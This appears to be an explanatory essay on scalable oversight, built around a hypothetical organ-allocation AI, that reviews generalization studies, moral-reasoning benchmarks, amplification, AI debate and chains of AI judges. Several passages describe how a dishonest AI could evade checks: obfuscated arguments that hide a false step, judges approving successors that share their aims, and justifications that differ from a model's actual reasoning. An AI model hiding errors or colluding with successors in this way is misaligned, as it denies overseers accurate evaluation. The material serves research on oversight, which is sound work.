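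In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues instead trained a model to evaluate solutions to easy problems, then used it to pick out or reinforce good solutions to harder ones. The idea is that the ability to recognize a good solution may extend further than the ability to produce one. In the organ case, engineers could train an evaluator on the panel's judgments about pairs and let it choose between rival schedules. According to a later summary by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, Sun's team found that evaluators could extend to harder problems even when models that produced solutions didn't necessarily do so.

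Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They suspected that earlier researchers had measured difficulty badly by relying on what people find difficult, so they measured it by which questions language models get wrong. They used a public leaderboard's results for six sets of questions, covering science, mathematics and several kinds of reasoning. Each set had 756 to 12,032 questions, and 4,354 to 5,870 models had answered it.

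They analysed the results with item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare exam questions. In its simplest form, each question has a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is about 2.718. If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If its ability is two units higher the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower the chance is 12%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. As a check, Kordi and colleagues tried the questions on a newer family of models whose results they had not used, and those models also did worse as the estimated difficulty rose.

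They then divided each set into ten equal bins, from the easiest questions to the hardest. They trained seven models on one bin at a time, tested each on the other nine, and compared its scores with those from before this training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighbouring bins but much worse on those from the middle of the range upwards.

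Across the six sets, training usually helped most on bins close to the one the model had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, the model sometimes did worse than it had with no extra training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones, and on the BBH reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at the easy ones. Results also varied by set and model. Training on one bin of school science questions barely changed performance on the others. On arithmetic problems, it helped one family of models across much of the difficulty range but mostly didn't help the other family.

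The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues also found that the benefit declined with distance, but they could see less of the decline because they used only two or three levels of difficulty. Most of their reported results also come from a model fresh from pre-training, which a few examples could help a great deal, while Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions. These models had less to gain, and further training on a narrow set of questions may have damaged skills they already had. Kordi and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show how much of the possible improvement easy questions provide, because where training on easy questions didn't help, training on questions as hard as the test questions might not have helped either.

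The models in both studies are also far weaker than the best of late 2026. Kordi and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. But the decline with distance was similar in all seven of their models, the smallest of which had 1 billion. If the organ AI shows a similar decline, a perfect record on pairs would be better evidence about its choices among three or four patients than about its schedule for 10,000.

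### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Kordi and colleagues also compared their estimates with the usual human measures of difficulty and found that the two barely matched. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in arithmetic problems, but −0.08 in the competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. The hardest bin for models can include questions that people find very easy.

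This matters for the argument about the organ AI, because "simple" and "hard" have so far meant simple and hard for people. People can assess the pairs but not the schedule, and we can't infer from this how difficult either is for the AI.

Questions that people find easy and questions that they find hard may contain much the same mixture of easy and hard questions for models. If so, a model that learns from the first group and does well on the second may not have extended its judgment very far. Kordi and colleagues think this is partly why earlier studies were so optimistic.

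It also means that people can't reliably tell how far the schedule is beyond the AI's training from how far it seems beyond them. The schedule might be easy for an AI that handles 10,000 records as readily as two. Or it might require the AI to do something the pairs never tested, such as keeping a promise to one patient consistent with thousands of later decisions.

The engineers can't measure that distance by the method Kordi and colleagues used, because it requires knowing whether each answer is right, but they could use the method on the panel's pairs. If they gave the 3,000 pairs to many different models, they could find out which pairs models tend to get wrong and see whether the organ AI does well on those too. They might discover that the panel had unknowingly tested the AI over a wide range of difficulty, or that nearly all the pairs were easy for models. In the second case, the AI's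 perfect record would be much less impressive.

### Tests of moral judgment

Most of these experiments use questions with factual or mathematical answers. To test moral judgment, researchers have to decide what counts as a good answer, and one approach is to ask experts what a good analysis should contain. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each, a professional philosopher wrote 10 to 30 criteria for marking an answer. Another AI then checks which criteria a model's answer meets. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75%.

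Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this test underrated the models because the philosophers had to list everything relevant, while the models had to write an analysis, which reasonably leaves some things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and had an AI check how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's rubric covered. The coverage percentages give more weight to the points that the philosophers marked as more important.

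| Model | Philosopher's rubric covered by the model's rubric | Philosopher's rubric satisfied by the model's written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three leading models covered about 83 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, which is good evidence that the models can identify the considerations that bear on a dilemma. A model could still list every relevant consideration and weigh them badly, so these figures don't show how often its verdicts are correct. The small models did almost as well as the large ones, and one did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure may not capture much of what separates good moral judgment from mediocre. Coverage may also partly reflect length, since a long list is more likely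 to include any given point. In a related comparison, the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many points of their own as the philosophers' did, although almost half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the analysis.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were narrower than the test's own instructions allowed. Some combined several demands, so an answer could make the main point and still fail. After two AIs rewrote these points to be more general, the models' average score for written analyses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. The rewriting makes the test fairer, but it also makes it easier, and AI models made most of the decisions about what was fair. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that nobody has given the written task to people for comparison, and that rubrics can't check whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it.

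A high score of this kind would show that the organ AI identifies waiting time, age, expected benefit and most other factors the panel would want it to consider. But the schedule also depends on how much weight each factor gets.

An AI may also reach acceptable verdicts for bad reasons. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) describe a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026 between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without a stable basis for it. A record of agreement with the panel measures performance, but Step 2 needs competence, because an imitation of good judgment that works for familiar dilemmas may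 fail in unfamiliar ones.

Libert and colleagues test for competence without deciding which verdicts are right. They reason that a competent judge's verdict shouldn't change when only the wording of a case does. In one scenario, an AI that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act at once to prevent a spill. Libert and colleagues worded each scenario five ways without changing the facts, and gave every version to nine leading models 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. In the most extreme result, rewording alone changed how often a model took a particular action by 99 percentage points. No model was consistent in all three scenarios, and consistency in one didn't predict consistency in another.

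This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the engineers could apply it to the schedule by rewording the patients' files without changing the facts and checking whether different patients got kidneys. A large change would be strong evidence against relying on the AI. If the results stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence in its favour, because an AI that always undervalued disabled patients would also give stable results.

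Another test is whether models can defend their judgments. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. An AI judge identified the kind of argument each model had used and asked critical questions suited to it. If a model had argued from an action's consequences, for example, the judge might ask how likely those consequences were. Two AI judges then scored the replies. The models generally defended their reasoning well. But each model whose reasoning was available to examine used one kind of argument before its verdict and a different kind in the justification it gave with the verdict in at least 20% of dilemmas. A convincing defence of the schedule might therefore reveal little about why the AI drew it up that way.

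### What a stand-in has to show

Every experiment that measured correctness used answers that someone already knew. Hase and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems, and the schedule is one of those questions.

Bowkis and colleagues, who examined plans to have AIs do safety research, explain what would close this gap. They distinguish the true task, which developers want an AI to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. For example, the true task might be designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, while the proxy might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests. For the organ AI, the true task is drawing up good schedules, and the proxy is choosing between two patients.

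Relying on a proxy requires three things. Doing well on the proxy must be a reliable sign of doing well on the true task, that connection must still hold when the AI moves from training to actual use, and the AI must still perform well there. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the last two, because developers can keep training an AI on the cases it meets in use. If artificial kidneys became common, for instance, the panel could judge some pairs that included patients who had one. But judging more pairs wouldn't show that skill with pairs is a reliable sign of skill with schedules.

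Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to establish that connection. One is for researchers to understand how models extend what they learn, so that they could predict the result without checking it. The research on weaker supervisors is a start, but most of its precise results concern much simpler systems than the organ AI. The other is for people to get better at evaluating the true task, for example by splitting it into parts, so that they could test the proxy against it directly.

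To develop and compare such methods, researchers need practice tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds. One is a task that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Engineers might train an AI on the choices that members of the public make between two patients, have it allocate one week's organs among 30 patients, and ask transplant specialists to mark the result. They could repeat this with larger groups and longer periods to see how quickly performance fell. The largest schedule that the specialists could mark would still be much smaller than the one the ministry wants, so the engineers would have to assume that the trend continued beyond that size.

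The other stand-in is a research problem that scientists solved after the cutoff of the AI's training data, so people know the solution but the AI can't have read it. This works well for questions that a trial can settle, such as whether a drug extends the life of a transplanted kidney. Ethics has no such trials. The nearest equivalent might be to train a model only on texts from before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright, and see whether it could work out from the moral judgments of the time that slavery is wrong. Success would show that a model can go beyond its teachers' beliefs and reach a conclusion that people now endorse. However, the researchers would have to rely on their own moral judgment to choose the example and mark the answer, which they can't do with the schedule.

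## Checking a verdict in parts

People who can't assess a case might break the judgment into many smaller ones that they can make, instead of trusting the AI. Suppose the organ AI supports its ten-year schedule with an argument of a million steps, and a panel member can assess any one of them in a minute. One step might be that a certain kidney will probably last eight years in a certain patient, and the next that another patient therefore has a stronger claim to it. If every step is right, the schedule is right too. One person would need more than eight years to read them all, so researchers have looked for ways to check such an argument by reading only a small part of it.

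### Combining smaller answers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification. Developers repeat three steps:

1. A person takes a question that is too big to answer alone, splits it into smaller questions, puts those to an AI model and combines its answers.
2. The developers train the model to imitate the combined answers, so that it can answer questions of that size directly.
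3. The person uses the improved model to answer bigger questions.

Suppose the organ AI can already allocate kidneys among ten patients, and the panel can check its answers. A panel member can combine ten of those answers to allocate kidneys among 100 patients, and training then teaches the AI to do this in one step. Two more rounds bring it to 10,000 patients, and nobody has to combine more than ten answers at a time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that, in practice, a human does not always need to produce the combined answer.

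The main danger is that errors build up. Suppose the AI is wrong about 1% of the groups of ten, and one wrong answer makes any combined answer that uses it wrong. If the errors are independent and nobody notices them, the AI will be wrong about 10% of the groups of 100, 63% of the groups of 1,000, and almost every group of 10,000. Errors grow more slowly if people notice bad answers or if a combined answer can be right despite a few wrong parts. The experiments in the 2018 paper showed that the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently, but they used algorithmic problems, which have definite answers.

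### Letting an opponent look for the error

Debate gives a second AI the job of noticing when an answer is bad, which amplification leaves to the person. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

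In their example, two AIs debate where a traveller should go on vacation, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear about beaches or temperatures, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. A single line of argument between strong debaters is therefore evidence about the arguments they didn't make. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't judge a champion's move, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score.

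A debate could get through the million steps quickly. The organ AI claims that they are all correct. Its opponent says which half contains an error, the AI defends that half, and the opponent then says which half of that half contains the error. Twenty rounds of halving reduce the million steps to one, which the panel judges. Irving and colleagues use the same method to show how a judge who can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime could settle how many primes there are below a very large number.

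The paper also proves a general result about what such a judge can settle. It replaces the person with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. On its own, this program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI proposes an answer, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as how to complete a sudoku. Each further turn in a debate extends the program's reach, because a debater can answer one objection with another. If the number of turns can grow with the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the program can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe.

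Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since people are not computer programs and no AI debates perfectly. They say debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which researchers have to test. Their small test used a program that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels of an image. When two AIs debated by choosing which pixels to reveal, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. A debate about the schedule would likewise need medical records that neither AI could alter.

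Irving and colleagues expected developers to hold debates mainly during training and then let the finished AI answer without one. The panel gets evidence about the actual schedule if two AIs debate it, but if the AI has only debated other questions, the panel is again relying on good behaviour in some cases to continue in others.

### Errors that nobody can find

Halving the argument works only if the opponent knows which half contains the error. The PSPACE result assumes this because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains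 that this may be impossible, because an AI's reasoning may be short but far too long to produce when written in steps that a person can judge.

If nobody writes the argument out in full, a dishonest AI can split it in a way that hides the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example with prime numbers. Two AIs discuss a huge number, the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both of them that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest AI says the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows at least one of these claims is false but loses because it can't say which.

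Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in debates between people about physics. The judge can't side with whoever complains that a long argument must contain a mistake, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The problem may be common where knowledge comes from experience. An AI that had studied thousands of schedules might recognize a bad one without being able to point to the step that went wrong, just as an experienced doctor can sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. Amplification has a similar weakness, since a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

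When neither AI can point to the error, the panel can still check steps at random. If 5% of the million steps are bad, the chance that 59 checks miss them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 agreed cases. Those checks take the panel an hour. But if only one step is bad, the panel needs about three million random checks to be equally sure of finding it, because many of them repeat earlier ones. Even without repeats, it would need 950,000.

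### Arguments that survive a few errors

An error in one step of a million-step argument matters only if it makes the whole argument fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to avoid the problem of hidden errors. In their version of debate, first published in 2025, the opponent only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error.

The prover, the AI that defends the claim, splits it into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, gives probabilities for them. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. They repeat this until they reach a claim a person can judge. The prover gains points if the estimate was wrong in the direction it said and loses points if it was wrong in the other, in proportion to the error. It can also gain points when the estimator's probabilities in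 one round are inconsistent with those it gave in the round before.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, and neither AI can tell which part is false. The estimator assigns each part a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one false. The prover picks a part and challenges the 90% as too low, and a person judges whether the part is true. The prover gains 0.1 points if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do about this well on average against any dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover does. But the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts, because the computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of parts.

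An honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend on every detail, since the estimator could defeat a delicate one by expressing a little doubt about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small chances of error in the parts lead to only a small chance of error in the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part changes

ρ (rho) measures how delicate the argument is. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 parts, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each part may be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. If the conclusion is instead that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The first published version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which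 three of the authors found and corrected.

A prover defending a true claim loses if the only arguments for it are delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules give no way to distinguish a delicate true argument from a delicate false one. A ministry that used such a debate might reject a good schedule, but that is usually less harmful than adopting a bad one.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The prover says which parts of its claim are true. It loses if its opponent shows that the argument is too delicate. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random to examine further, with more important parts more likely to be picked. The opponent doesn't have to know, or even estimate, which parts are false.

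The million steps show how much this can help. Suppose the case for the schedule rests on 100 considerations, each of those on 100 more, and each of those on 100 steps that a person can judge. A claim counts as true if more than half of its parts are true, and at every level the organ AI labels 67 of the 100 parts true. If the main claim is false, at least 17 of those 67 parts are false, so picking one of the 67 at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. The same holds at the next two levels, so each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false step. After 191 debates, each with one human judgment, the chance of missing the error is below 5%. But if every claim needs all 100 of its parts to be true, finding a single bad step again takes about three million attempts.

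Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do much better if human judgment is a "black box", meaning that people answer questions but nobody can examine how they reach their answers. Both proofs also treat those answers as correct by definition. If everyone on the panel undervalues disabled patients, the debate will lead to a schedule that undervalues them too.

### When the checker makes mistakes

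People also make random mistakes when they check claims. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a review in which an AI of unlimited ability defends a claim and a fallible person checks it. The goal is to limit two kinds of error, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one.

One example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Before the review starts, the organizer lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks pass. The AI can't protect a false claim by arguing well, because the decision depends only on the checks and the AI doesn't choose them.

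The chance of each kind of error depends on three quantities. Let s be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, c the chance that the person performs a check correctly, and a the chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs. After n checks:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c × s)ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

Suppose again that the panel wants to catch an argument in which 5% of the steps are bad, but the person checking makes a mistake 1% of the time. It now takes 60 checks instead of 59 to bring the limit on the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. The effect on true claims is much larger. If the person wrongly rejects a sound step 1% of the time, an argument with no bad steps has only about a 55% chance of passing 59 checks. If the AI also fails to provide the necessary details in 1% of rounds, that chance falls to about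 31%. Adding checks therefore reduces the chance of accepting any claim, whether true or false.

The panel could reduce this problem by having a second member check every step that fails and rejecting the schedule only if both find fault with that step. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other, a sound argument survives 60 checks more than 99% of the time, and the chance of accepting a false one stays below 5%. But two people may well misread the same confusing step. Zhang and colleagues also require the person's error rate to hold even when an AI deliberately words its answers to be hard to check, and an average from past reviews doesn't establish that.

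They also show when checking parts is better than checking the whole. In one example, a person verifies the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. Under the error rates they assume, the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2% if the person multiplies everything out, but is at most 3.3% if the person does five quick random checks. This works because each quick check has at least an even chance of exposing any wrong answer. For the conference schedule, a check may have only one chance in 100 of exposing a wrong one. If the person checking is right 90% of the time, the organizer would need 332 passed checks, but the list has only 100 requirements.

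These limits rest on assumed error rates, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks. A 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is a reason for caution. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues also restrict their model to claims that are definitely true or false and exclude contested judgments. The panel could use it to confirm that no kidney goes to two patients or that the schedule uses everyone's correct waiting time, but not that a child's youth has the right weight against twelve years of waiting.

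### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments on whether debate helps people gave conflicting results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two that used the same set of questions about stories. Debate didn't help in Parrish and colleagues' 2022 experiment, where the judges could read the story briefly. It did help in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where the judges never saw the story but could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

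In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. In 448 sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

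*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one exchange, so earlier debates couldn't influence them. In some versions, a group of participants judged the same debate and combined their answers.

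| Subject and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Little-known science, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate helped and a single adviser didn't, and the results of Rahman and colleagues suggest why. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had started with the right one gave it up. Participants with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of all sessions with an adviser and 8.6% of debates. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for these participants and 4.7 for sceptical ones, and the smaller advantage could have been chance.

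The gains were real but modest. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 57.6% of people chose the right statement of two after a debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. What people learned didn't clearly carry over to related questions. When the final question was about a different aspect of the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. Judges who are right 58% of the time may still be useful in training, where the errors of many judges can partly cancel out, but their approval would give the ministry little reason to accept one particular schedule.

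Weighted voting did better than a single judge, which favours using a panel. Discussion was riskier. In experiments with AI judges, when a group's members were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse groups showed the opposite pattern.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

Developers would like AI judges to replace people in most debates, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates did not consistently help such judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

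Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and argued for its solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and the researchers could check every solution automatically. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two it made no difference.

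Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds had no measurable effect. An organ panel might therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking another AI for its single best objection to the schedule and checking it against the records.

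A judge may also know too little to check anything useful. Zhang and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 question the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models still did well on that test, accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

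These experiments show that hearing an opponent can help a judge answer a question that fits into a short exchange. None of them split a long argument into a tree and followed one branch down to a single step, so the idea that a few hundred human judgments could check a million steps is still supported only by theory.

### When the judgment doesn't split

Every method for checking parts needs a way to combine them into an overall verdict. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule before the debate begins, for example that a claim is true if most of its parts are. That is reasonable for questions such as what the published studies show. On an ethical question, people may disagree about the rule itself. The panel might agree that a schedule is good for children, bad for patients in remote areas and average on waiting times. It would still have to decide whether the schedule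 was acceptable overall, and no further fact about children or remote areas would settle that.

The AI could propose a rule, such as weighting each consideration and adding up the results. But fixed weights can fail when considerations interact. If the panel tested the rule on small cases and approved it there, it would be assuming that a rule that works for two patients also works for 10,000, which is the kind of extrapolation it was trying to avoid.

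The stability condition also suits some moral claims better than others. "This schedule gives patients more years of life than the current system" can be true despite many small mistakes about individual patients, but a single unjust decision among 10,000 patients makes "This schedule treats no patient unjustly" false. A computer can check every patient if it can recognize the injustice, such as a patient losing their place because of their race. If recognizing it takes human judgment, random checks are no quicker than looking at everyone. Debate is therefore better at supporting claims about total benefit than claims about what each person is owed, unless the opponent can find the person who was wronged.

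Individual decisions can also look right when the overall pattern is wrong. Suppose the schedule favours patients who live near a large hospital in thousands of nearly equal choices. A panel member who looked at any one of these choices would find it acceptable. An opponent could expose the pattern only if it thought to count the choices by patients' distance from a hospital and the panel agreed that the difference mattered.

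The panel may find it easier to compare two schedules than to assess one. As in the debate about vacations, an opponent could challenge the organ AI's schedule by proposing a better one. If the alternative gave 300 more patients a kidney and left nobody worse off, the panel could check the difference without understanding either schedule in full. But most real alternatives would help some patients and harm others. If one schedule saved more years of life and the other left fewer people waiting more than a decade, the AIs could report the size of each difference, but the panel would still have to weigh them.

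## Passing approval up a chain of AIs

A panel that can't compare two schedules might still choose a better judge. It could pick an AI slightly better than its own members at judging allocations, let that AI pick a better one, and continue until some AI can assess a schedule for 10,000 patients. Iterated amplification also works in rounds, but it has people help build each answer by splitting up the question. Here people approve only the first judge, and the final judgment depends on how well each judge chooses the next.

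### The escalating ladder

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes such a chain and calls it the "escalating ladder". Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade AIs on them. Developers modify the AIs to score better, until they are somewhat better philosophers than most people. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and each round raises the standard to the limit of what the current graders can assess.

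The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. The post's example is Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher whose work is easier to recognize as very good than to match. One reader replied on Forethought's site that this assumption was "not at all obvious". The example also supports less than the ladder needs, because many philosophers who admire Parfit reject some of his conclusions. They recognize his skill, which may or may not have led him to the truth.

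The plan's best feature is that graders on the ladder are supposed to mark how well an AI reasons, not whether they agree with it. If they rewarded agreement, each AI would learn its grader's opinions, including the mistaken ones. An AI that argued well that the organ panel had undervalued disabled patients would lose marks. Marking the reasoning rewards that argument, so a prejudice could disappear higher up the ladder.

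Bentham's Bulldog allows one exception. A sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, shows that the reasoning must have gone badly wrong. The same would be true of a schedule that gave every kidney to patients over 90. Most schedules aren't obviously wrong, so the graders could judge them only by the argument. Training would then reward persuasive arguments whether or not their conclusions were right, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments.

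The post concedes that the ladder might not lead to the truth. Perhaps an ideal Kantian, who judges acts by duties, is no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, who judges them by total welfare. Different ladders could then produce increasingly skilful AIs that never agreed. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who are competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that ethics may be similar. But biologists had fossils and living species to study, and there is no comparable evidence for how much a child's youth should count against an adult's twelve years of waiting.

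Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that at some level the ability to recognize good philosophy may no longer exceed the ability to produce it, but would be surprised if this advantage stopped abruptly. It could also fade gradually, and graders might not notice they had lost it, because they could still read arguments and give marks.

As a check, the post suggests training several different AIs as graders and trusting the conclusions their successors converge on. Convergence is good evidence if the AIs reach their views separately, but weaker if they learned from much the same texts and the same philosophers graded the first generation. The post also describes Carl Shulman's plan to select AIs by their record on questions with checkable answers, which the next section discusses.

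### What each approval has to support

Even if the panel has good reason to trust the first AI's verdicts about patients, that doesn't give it reason to trust the AI's choice of a successor, just as an excellent surgeon may be bad at hiring surgeons. The panel could test how well the AI chooses by asking it to rank several other AIs whose judgment on pairs of patients the panel has already measured. The panel would also have to believe that the AI chose honestly and didn't favour successors that shared one of its aims. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition therefore applies at every step, both to judging and to choosing judges.

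If every choice is sound, the last AI's verdict on the schedule may be well justified, but the panel may still lack good reason to rely on it. The panel has direct evidence only about the first step. For the fifteenth, it relies on the approval of the fourteenth judge, which it trusts because the thirteenth approved it, and so on. Success in the first few steps is some evidence about later ones, but the later judges are more capable than any that people have tested.

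Patients rely on a chain like this whenever they trust a surgeon, because they are also trusting the examiners who passed the surgeon and the board that appointed the examiners. But a run of deaths after routine operations would eventually expose bad examiners, whereas AI judges that weighed patients' competing claims wrongly would leave no evidence that visible.

### How errors add up

Suppose each judge has a 98% chance of choosing a successor that really is better, failures are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that every step succeeds is then about 67% in a chain of 20 steps (0.98²⁰) and about 36% in a chain of 50.

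Replacing failed judges would raise these figures considerably. The panel could test every judge, including the twentieth, on pairs of patients, and the developers could replace each one that failed with a sound one. If the tests caught half of the failures, each step would be 99% reliable and the chain of 20 about 82%. If they caught nine in ten, the chain would be about 96% reliable. However, an AI that judges pairs perfectly but schedules badly would pass these tests, and so might all the judges it approved.

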